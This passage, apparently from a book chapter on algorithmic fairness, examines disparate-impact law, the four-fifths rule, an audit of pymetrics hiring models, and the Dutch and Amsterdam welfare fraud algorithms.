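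The repair to the cost score included no similar compensation. Obermeyer and colleagues planned to improve future versions, but their plan did not include finding patients whom earlier versions had passed over. Compensation was easier for kidney patients because the network controlled the waiting list and could restore the exact amount of time each patient had lost. An old blood test could also show when a patient's waiting time should have started. A patient who went without a nurse in 2014 may have suffered complications that joining the programme later could not undo. Still, a hospital could have recalculated its old scores and offered the next available places to the patients it had missed.

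The transplant network also accepted that the old formula had wronged people. In *Change addressing disparity for black kidney patients takes effect*, a statement from UNOS, which ran the network, board president Jerry McCauley said the calculation had "unfairly delayed care for many Black patients with kidney failure".

### Who benefited

In March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of US kidney transplants between January 2022 and June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 Black patients received credit for waiting time. The median credit was 1.7 years, which is large given an average wait of three to five years. By the end of the study, 7,484 of these patients had received a kidney. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the credit policy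 began, then levelled off.

The rate for other patients did not change significantly and remained highest for white patients. A doctor who was not involved in the study took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed anyone else. But moving some patients up the queue moves others down, and the rise in the overall transplant rate during these years may have hidden a small harm to them. The study also compared rates before and after the policy, so other changes at the time may have affected the result.

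Fewer than one in three Black patients on the list received credit. Some had never lost time because of the formula, but others could not prove they had. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom the network had identified for review. Only 109 received credit, averaging 2.7 years, and one of them gained 21 years. Another 104 had no suitable test results on file. The rest had already received a transplant, left the list or died by the time the centre reviewed their cases.

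Jesse Schold, who led another national study, suggested that patients with better access to health care probably had more old test results to find. Glasgow (2026) reports in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* that Schold also found large differences between transplant centres, perhaps because some were better at finding records. The poor access to care that lowered the algorithm's cost predictions for Black patients could therefore also leave them without the test results they needed for credit. Obayemi and colleagues suggest that centres hire staff to help patients request old results from other clinics and laboratories.

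The policy covered only people already on the waiting list. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure, and some learn that they have kidney disease only when they need emergency dialysis. Garimella told ConsultantLive that getting onto the list "remains the challenge". Extra waiting time also could not restore the health people had lost while they waited. Patients had filed at least ten lawsuits against UNOS over the old formula by October 2024 (Robinson, 2024, *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*).

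## Hiring algorithms and the four-fifths rule

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés that the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the software did not rate men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Reuters revealed the project in 2018, citing five people who knew about it.

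Amazon's engineers changed the software to ignore those terms, but they could not be sure that it would not treat others the same way. The software also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at its ratings without relying on them alone. Nobody published the shares of men and women it recommended, so the size of the disparity is unknown. An employer using such a tool in the United States would have good reason to calculate those shares, because employment law has a statistical test for disparities.

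### From Griggs to the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Until it took effect in July 1965, Duke Power, an electricity company, employed Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, only in the labour department. The best-paid job there paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day the law took effect, the company began requiring new recruits to the other departments to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined before the diploma requirement were doing the same jobs satisfactorily without a diploma.

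In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company for requiring a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Both requirements kept Black workers out and had little to do with performing the jobs. The ruling established disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The Court noted that Black workers in the state had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. Duke Power could not use the results of that schooling to exclude people from jobs they could do without a diploma, even though it had not created the schools. If the jobs had called for a diploma, the company could have kept that requirement despite its unequal effects.

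In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). These contain the four-fifths rule, the 80% test that Sweeney borrowed to judge online adverts. It compares each group's selection rate, s(g), with that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = s(g) ÷ s(most selected group)

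An employer that selects half of its male applicants and 38% of its female applicants has an impact ratio of 0.76 for women, and the four-fifths rule flags any ratio below 0.8. The rule is a looser form of demographic parity, which requires a ratio of 1.

The ratio can be a poor guide to how much a gap matters. An employer that selects 95% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, although it rejects Black applicants four times as often. An employer that selects 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point. The guidelines therefore let agencies act on smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant, and disregard larger ones that are based on only a few applicants.

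Employers can't offset a biased test by later favouring the group it disadvantaged. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam, and Black candidates passed at about 68% of the rate of white candidates. The agency then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the exam, because Title VII protects each person the exam shut out. The same reasoning would apply to an algorithm that decides which applications a recruiter reads.

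In 1989, the Supreme Court made disparate impact cases harder for workers to win. Congress partly reversed that decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the worker can still win by pointing to an equally effective practice with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

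A low impact ratio can therefore start a case, but it does not prove a violation. To defend a test, employers usually run a validation study, which checks whether people who do well on the test also do well in the job. The study relies on performance ratings, so unfair ratings make the study unfair too.

### Writing the rule into a model

Some vendors of hiring software try to satisfy the four-fifths rule before a client uses their product. One was pymetrics, which assessed applicants with short online games instead of résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The 16 games measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, altruism and planning. For each job, the client chose at least 50 employees who already did that work to play the games. Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish these employees from random people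 in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

The company also tried to debias every model. A developer who treats the four-fifths rule as a constraint looks for the most accurate model that satisfies:

lowest group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate ≥ 0.8

The same model and cutoff apply to every applicant, and the model does not need race as an input. The developer needs data on race only to test each version of the model on a sample of people.

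This method limits the disparity without checking whether the games measure anything that matters. The label was whether someone already worked in the role, so the model favored applicants who played like the current staff. If the employer had hired badly or narrowly in the past, the model would reproduce that pattern, and the constraint would correct it only where it produced a gap between the groups tested.

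In 2021, researchers at Northeastern University published *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, an audit of the company's system. It covered seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them to avoid adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a disparity that fails the test. Pymetrics paid for the audit and employed four of the paper's eight authors. The funding is a reason for caution, but the larger limitation is that the audit only checked how the company built its models. A model that passes on a test sample may still fail when different people apply.

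### Passing overall and failing job by job

Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues records of what happened to 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, in industries from finance to warehousing. Under the agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information but could not veto the findings.

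The combined records pass the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics reported similar results in 2023. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and combining jobs can hide a failure. In this invented example, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for each of two positions.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
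|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 500 (50%) | 350 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse worker | 500 (50%) | 600 (60%) | 0.83 |
| Both together | 1,000 (50%) | 950 (47.5%) | 0.95 |

The combined ratio looks excellent, but the extra recommendations for warehouse work don't help a Black applicant who wants to be an analyst.

Of the 1,746 positions, 772 had enough data for Bommasani and colleagues to test each one separately. Of those 772, 82 (10.62%) had adverse impact on Black applicants. The table gives their results for the four racial groups they studied. "Flagged" means that the position had adverse impact on that group.

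| | Overall selection rate | Positions flagged | Applications to flagged positions | Applicants to at least one flagged position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 18.53% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 30.70% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% | 1.09% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse because one is a share of applications and the other is a share of applicants. Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Neither figure is the share of Black applicants whom the models rejected, or the share who lost a recommendation because of the disparity.

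A third figure comes closer to measuring the harm. If the flagged positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded at this stage. That is about 29% of the 39,986 applications Black people sent to those positions, and 7.45% of all their applications. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320.

Black applicants fared worse in some occupations than others. Their average impact ratio was 0.65 in architecture and engineering, though this covered only eight positions, and 0.94 in sales. Gender on its own mattered much less than race, with 17 positions flagged for adverse impact on women and one for adverse impact on men. But 50.78% of Black women applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black women. This is partly because the comparison is stricter, since each combination of race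 and gender is compared with the most successful combination.

Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not say why so many failed after the company had tried to debias them. One possible explanation is that the applicants differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the models. They also could not say whether any employer broke the law. An employer might have been able to show that its model was job-related, and no one knows whether an equally effective model with a smaller disparity was available.

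### Chance and missing data

A small employer can fail the four-fifths rule by luck. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted a position only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was also statistically significant. For groups A and B, with n(A) and n(B) applicants, the test is:

z = [s(A) − s(B)] ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n(A) + 1/n(B))]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined, and the absolute value of z must be at least 1.96. In the analyst example, z is about 6.8. If only 40 people from each group had applied, with the same selection rates, z would be about 1.4 and the gap could easily be due to chance.

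Even this test goes wrong about one time in twenty when no real gap exists, and the researchers ran it on hundreds of positions. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. It ranks the m results by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than:

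0.05 × k/m

Only the first k results count as significant, and on average no more than about 5% of them should be false alarms. The correction reduced the number of positions flagged for Black applicants from 136 to 82, and for Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6, so most of the gaps for Hispanic applicants were too weak to rely on. Bommasani and colleagues note that regulators might still care about the uncorrected results, since an agency investigates particular employers and does not test every position at once.

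Missing data on race is a bigger problem. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants for their race, and only about 40% of applicants gave it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their totals are too low, because they could not count affected applicants whose race was unknown and could not test positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They are probably right about the totals, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who gave their race played the games differently from those who didn't.

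Many of the positions may also not be covered by US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city in the records was London. The four-fifths rule is still a useful benchmark for these positions, but failing it would not have the same legal consequences in Britain or India.

### People rejected everywhere

Some applicants failed with every employer they tried. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Of those who applied to ten, 4% received none.

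Some people will be unlucky every time even if each employer decides independently. If the positions have selection rates s(1) to s(k), the chance of k rejections is:

[1 − s(1)] × [1 − s(2)] × … × [1 − s(k)]

The average position recommended 58.2% of its applicants. At that rate, someone who applied to four positions would have about a 3% chance of being rejected by all four if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rate for each position and found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than independent decisions would produce, however many positions they had applied to.

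One reason to expect this is that the company stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one bad result could affect someone's applications to several employers. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, although few people applied to two of them. Bommasani and colleagues call this dependence on one supplier an algorithmic monoculture.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. There, rejections by different companies were consistent with independent decisions. The comparison suggests that sharing a vendor matters, but it is inconclusive because the economists had designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants vary in quality, so recruiters deciding separately might also agree that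 someone was unsuitable. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

To find out whether some people would be rejected by every model, pymetrics ran the game results of 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Because people apply to far fewer than 495 jobs, the researchers also looked only at jobs similar to those each person had tried. Applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

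The number of people affected in these records is small. 84% of applicants applied only once, and 522 applied exactly ten times, so the 4% affected in that group is about 21 people. But the records cover only one vendor, and more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies were using another, HireVue, in 2023. The four-fifths rule protects these applicants only if they belong to a protected group that is rejected disproportionately. A model could reject the same people everywhere and still have an impact ratio of exactly 1 at every employer.

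### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end the use of disparate impact wherever possible and directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC was closing its outstanding disparate impact complaints. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. These organisations include police departments, some of which use the kinds of algorithm that earlier critics had challenged.

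The fullest legal argument for this retreat is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion Justice Department lawyers wrote for the EEOC in June. They argue that almost every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so employers constantly risk being sued. Defending a practice with a validation study is expensive, and the guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one common type of study. It is cheaper to equalize selection rates across groups. The government would then be pressing employers to make decisions by race, which the Constitution forbids the government itself to do.

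Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, set an exam for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. White firefighters and one Hispanic colleague sued for discrimination and won, because the city did not have strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact suit.

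The opinion keeps disparate impact but narrows it in three ways. An employer would need to show only that its practice is a reasonable way to pursue a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel would also presume that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are related to the job, although the Supreme Court struck down these same requirements in *Griggs*. The office distinguishes that case by arguing that the circumstances at Duke Power, such as its segregated jobs and the timing of the tests, suggested intentional discrimination.

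The Justice Department announced that employers could now use such tests without fear of breaking the law merely because groups scored differently. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the opinion would "allow businesses to hire based on performance".

Civil rights advocates can reply that the doctrine was meant to protect job performance. Duke Power turned away people who could do the work, and the law let it keep any test that identified capable workers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made a similar argument in her dissent in *Ricci*. She wrote that an employer should be free to drop a test if it has good reason to doubt the test is necessary, and that New Haven did. An old union agreement made written questions count for 60% of the result, although other cities had found better ways to assess whether someone could command firefighters in an emergency. Ginsburg also noted that in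 the early 1970s, Black and Hispanic people made up 30% of the city's population but 3.6% of its firefighters.

The history of pymetrics gives some support to both sides. The company considered racial outcomes when it built its models, as the government's lawyers would predict, and the four-fifths rule gave it an incentive to even out its selection rates whether or not its games predicted good work. But under the lawyers' remedy, employers would need less proof that their tests work. The remedy would also protect most algorithms that predict something an employer values, as Barocas and Selbst had warned. A rule focused on intent is badly suited to a tool like Amazon's, which marked down women although nobody had designed it to.

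The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch, and its opinions do not bind courts. The EEOC itself has little power to change the law on this point, because it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, according to its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026). It can, however, withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, which are its own interpretation of the statute. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the commission planned to do this in two stages, starting with a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The rescission was still pending in early December.

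Other changes came sooner. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. In October, the EEOC withdrew its advice on screening applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Such screening can extend the effects of unequal policing to hiring.

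The commission also decided to stop collecting the data that can reveal disparities. Since 1966, it had required employers with at least 100 workers to report those workers' race and sex each year. It estimated that the reports took employers 5.2 million hours and cost them $273 million a year, and said they were of little use for enforcement. In December 2026, it voted 2–1 to end them, as Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*. The reports helped the commission decide where to look, though they could not have exposed the 82 positions at pymetrics because they cover the people a company employs, not those it turns away.

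### Is debiasing itself discrimination?

An employer that debiases a hiring algorithm risks a complaint from applicants who lose out as a result. Whether the complaint has merit depends a good deal on the debiasing method.

The 1991 Act clearly forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, because of race or sex. This rules out, in hiring, the kind of separate thresholds that could have equalised COMPAS's error rates.

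Correcting an error is much easier to defend. When Amazon's engineers stopped their software from penalising the word "women's", they removed a factor that had nothing to do with writing good code. An employer could make the same change purely to find better programmers. The employer may need to compare results for men and women to discover the mistake, but it can do so without treating any applicant differently.

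The difficult case is the method pymetrics used, where a developer chooses between models partly by their effect on each group. All applicants face the same model, but some would have been recommended by the version the developer rejected. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to New Haven discarding an exam after people had studied for it and taken it, but said that employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that this distinction permits many kinds of debiasing, because applicants have no scores to lose before a model is in use.

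The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view. It argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance, because some group is "balanced down". The opinion doesn't mention algorithms, but its reasoning seems to cover a developer who picks a model to reach a ratio of 0.8.

That view is hard to reconcile with another part of the same opinion. Workers can still win a disparate impact case by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity, and the office treats such a refusal as a sign of discrimination. Suppose two models predict performance equally well, but one has an impact ratio of 0.7 and the other 0.9. An employer that knowingly keeps the first risks a disparate impact suit, but switching to the second because of its ratio may lead to a disparate treatment suit. The sensible reading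 is that an employer may choose the second model when it is just as accurate, but a cautious company might decide not to calculate the ratios at all. The Supreme Court left open in *Ricci* whether fear of a disparate impact suit can ever justify treating people differently by race under the Constitution.

### Private suits, states and cities

Title VII still contains the three steps that Congress added in 1991, and workers can sue under them whatever the EEOC does. The National Law Review points out that withdrawing the guidelines could even hurt employers, who would still have to defend their tests in court but without an official method for proving them valid.

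The best-known private suit over a hiring algorithm is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims go ahead. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

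If other courts accept this reasoning, the company that builds a model will have a legal reason to test it, and a single case could cover many employers. A case of that scope would fit the pattern Bommasani and colleagues found, in which one vendor's scores affected the same person's applications for different jobs. In May 2025, the judge allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his claim of age discrimination. That claim rests on a separate law, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded disparate impact by age from its opinion.

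Some states are strengthening their rules while the federal government retreats. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for race. California's regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025. These laws can affect hiring in other states, because a company that hires in many states may find it easier to follow the strictest law everywhere. They will also apply to newer tools, such as language models that rank résumés.

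The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring algorithms as high-risk. Their makers will have to examine the training data for bias, manage risks and allow for human oversight, but the Act sets no equivalent of the 80% threshold. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027.

New York City has the law closest to the four-fifths rule. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that rely on an automated hiring tool must commission an independent audit every year and publish the impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can keep using its tool as long as it publishes the figure. Employers also decide whether their tools fall under the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from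 only 18. Outsiders cannot tell whether the others were breaking the law or had concluded that it did not apply to them.

The city's rules also let a vendor combine data from several employers, and the official example appears to merge all the positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating the impact ratio separately for each position. The city's method would have produced a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants from their records, hiding the 82 positions that failed.

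## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands

Governments use algorithms to decide whom to investigate. A Dutch model for checking benefit claims became part of a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Meanwhile, Amsterdam was trying to build a fair model of its own, and it let outsiders examine the result.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The state pays it in advance, using the parents' estimates of their income and hours, and later recovers any overpayment. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits agency used a risk model to choose which new or changed claims its staff should check by hand. The model covered both childcare and rent benefits.

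*Beantwoording vragen Commissie AUT t.b.v. eindadvies* (2019), the agency's answers to an official advisory committee, describes how the model worked. It gave each claim points on dozens of indicators, such as how far the family lived from the childcare, and added them up to get a risk score. It learned the point values from earlier claims that staff had corrected by a large amount.

Nationality was one of the indicators. The agency's later study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the Dutch data protection authority ruled this use unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020 and fined the tax authority in December 2021. Amnesty International called the practice racial profiling. A 2022 analysis found that another indicator, linked to Dutch residents' identification numbers, also had a discriminatory effect.

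In its answers to the committee, the agency compares the 1,000 highest-scoring applicants in each run with everyone else. It also describes a separate check that selected childcare claims based solely on whether they exceeded €20,000 a year.

| | Without Dutch nationality | Household income under €20,000 | Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 highest risk scores | 21.2% | 82.3% | 86.9% |
| Claims above €20,000 | 13.3% | 32.8% | 44.4% |
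| Other applicants | 4.5% | 7.3% | 14.0% |

The check on large claims also disproportionately affected people without Dutch nationality, so deleting nationality from the risk model would probably have reduced the disparity but not eliminated it.

Staff did not know why the model had picked a claim, so they checked every condition for the benefit. Parents also struggled to find out why they had been checked, and according to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, even the files they managed to see did not make this clear.

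The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article first published by MIT Technology Review. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families went into debt, and some fell into poverty.

### What the repayment rules did

A high risk score delayed payment on a new claim while a member of staff decided what to do, but it did not by itself cause anyone to lose their benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 claims that the model selected.

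Those decisions were ruinous because the agency read the law as making the benefit all or nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mother receives €10,000 towards childcare costing €12,000, but can prove that she paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. She would owe the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule might take back a few hundred euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted the agency's reading until October 2019. Officials also tended to treat mistakes as fraud.

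The agency's study helps separate the model's role in this from the role of the rules. It compared 600 childcare claims selected by the model with 600 that staff had checked because the amounts were large. The agency treated the two groups similarly, and where its treatment differed, it was often more lenient with the model's group. For example, when parents did not fully answer a request for documents, the agency sent a reminder to 71 of 221 in the model's group (32%) and 14 of 197 in the other (7%). Without a reminder, the next step was to cut or stop the benefit.

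Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 were later officially recognized as victims of the scandal. That is far fewer than the 35,000 parents in the Pulitzer Center article, which suggests that most victims came under suspicion in other ways, such as investigations of everyone who used a particular childcare provider. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives the algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal, which seems too strong given these figures.

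The figures are limited because the agency was studying itself, although two outside professors checked its methods, and because it did not examine whether the model had selected the right people. The count of victims is also unreliable. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports a newspaper's finding that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, each of whom received €30,000 or more.

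Still, the model's use of nationality was a serious wrong, because the model selected families for a process that could ruin them. Demographic parity could have changed which families entered that process without reducing how many did.

In November 2026, a court in The Hague ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards one mother's children because it could have foreseen that years of demanding money back would harm them (van Arendonk, *Rechter oordeelt*, 2026). The government aims to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027 but expects to miss that date (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

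### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications in place of caseworkers. At the time, caseworkers screened every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Under the new system, people would still investigate and make the final decision.

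Amsterdam wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people from falling into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city predicted that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

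Amsterdam had abandoned an earlier scorecard that used gender, education, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how each input affects the score.

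The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was subjective. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the model could learn the same bias. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city did not follow this advice, though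 Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* page (2024) later described the council's input as valuable.

### Sharing out wrongful investigations

Because a needless investigation can do harm, the city wanted each group to bear an equal share of them. It chose a norm that Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calls false positive share. This is the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags, and it must be the same for every group g:

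P(D = 1 and Y = 0 | G = g)

Here D = 1 means the model flags the application, and Y = 0 means there was no good reason to investigate it. The false positive rate is different because it counts only people whose applications did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
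| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a disparity against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one against Dutch applicants. This is the same conflict between norms that arose over COMPAS. The city rejected the last measure because, in its view, that measure focused on efficiency rather than on the model's effect on vulnerable groups.

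The difference between the two middle rows matters more than the similar names suggest. If p is the base rate, the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, then:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

The table implies base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to 13.7% with the base rates unchanged, it would have met its norm. But a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. The norm therefore allows the city to investigate a group's innocent members more often if it has recorded more errors for that group.

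The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's fairness norm, people without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, even though nationality was not an input to the model. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

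Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the team used reweighting, a debiasing method that makes some training records count more than others. A standard formula gives a record from group g with label y the weight:

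P(G = g) × P(Y = y) ÷ P(G = g and Y = y)

Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 were investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 were. The formula gives the 40 a weight of 1.25 and the 60 a weight of about 0.83, so each set counts as 50 people. For people who were not investigation-worthy, the two nationality groups swap weights. In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps to predict the label, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that correlate with nationality.

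After Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Reweighting makes sense if past investigators were too quick to find fault with one group. But it makes the same correction if that group actually made more errors, and it leaves individual mistakes in the labels. It also corrects only the disparity the team chooses. Amsterdam did not try to correct the disparity against men. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting by nationality widened this gap.

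Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in a letter that the reweighted model might still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

### The pilot

The city published its claims for the model in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Algorithm Register, a government list of public-sector algorithms. The city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The register now marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes these claims.

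In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model over a few months, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The disparities reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often. The journalists found that applicants with children fared worse too, which the city had not checked.

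The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and these were barely more likely to find a real problem than those started by caseworkers. The comparison is imperfect because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare their judgements with the model's output.

The model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, so its threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the excess of investigations. The city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversal of the disparities is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, for example, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of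 the time.

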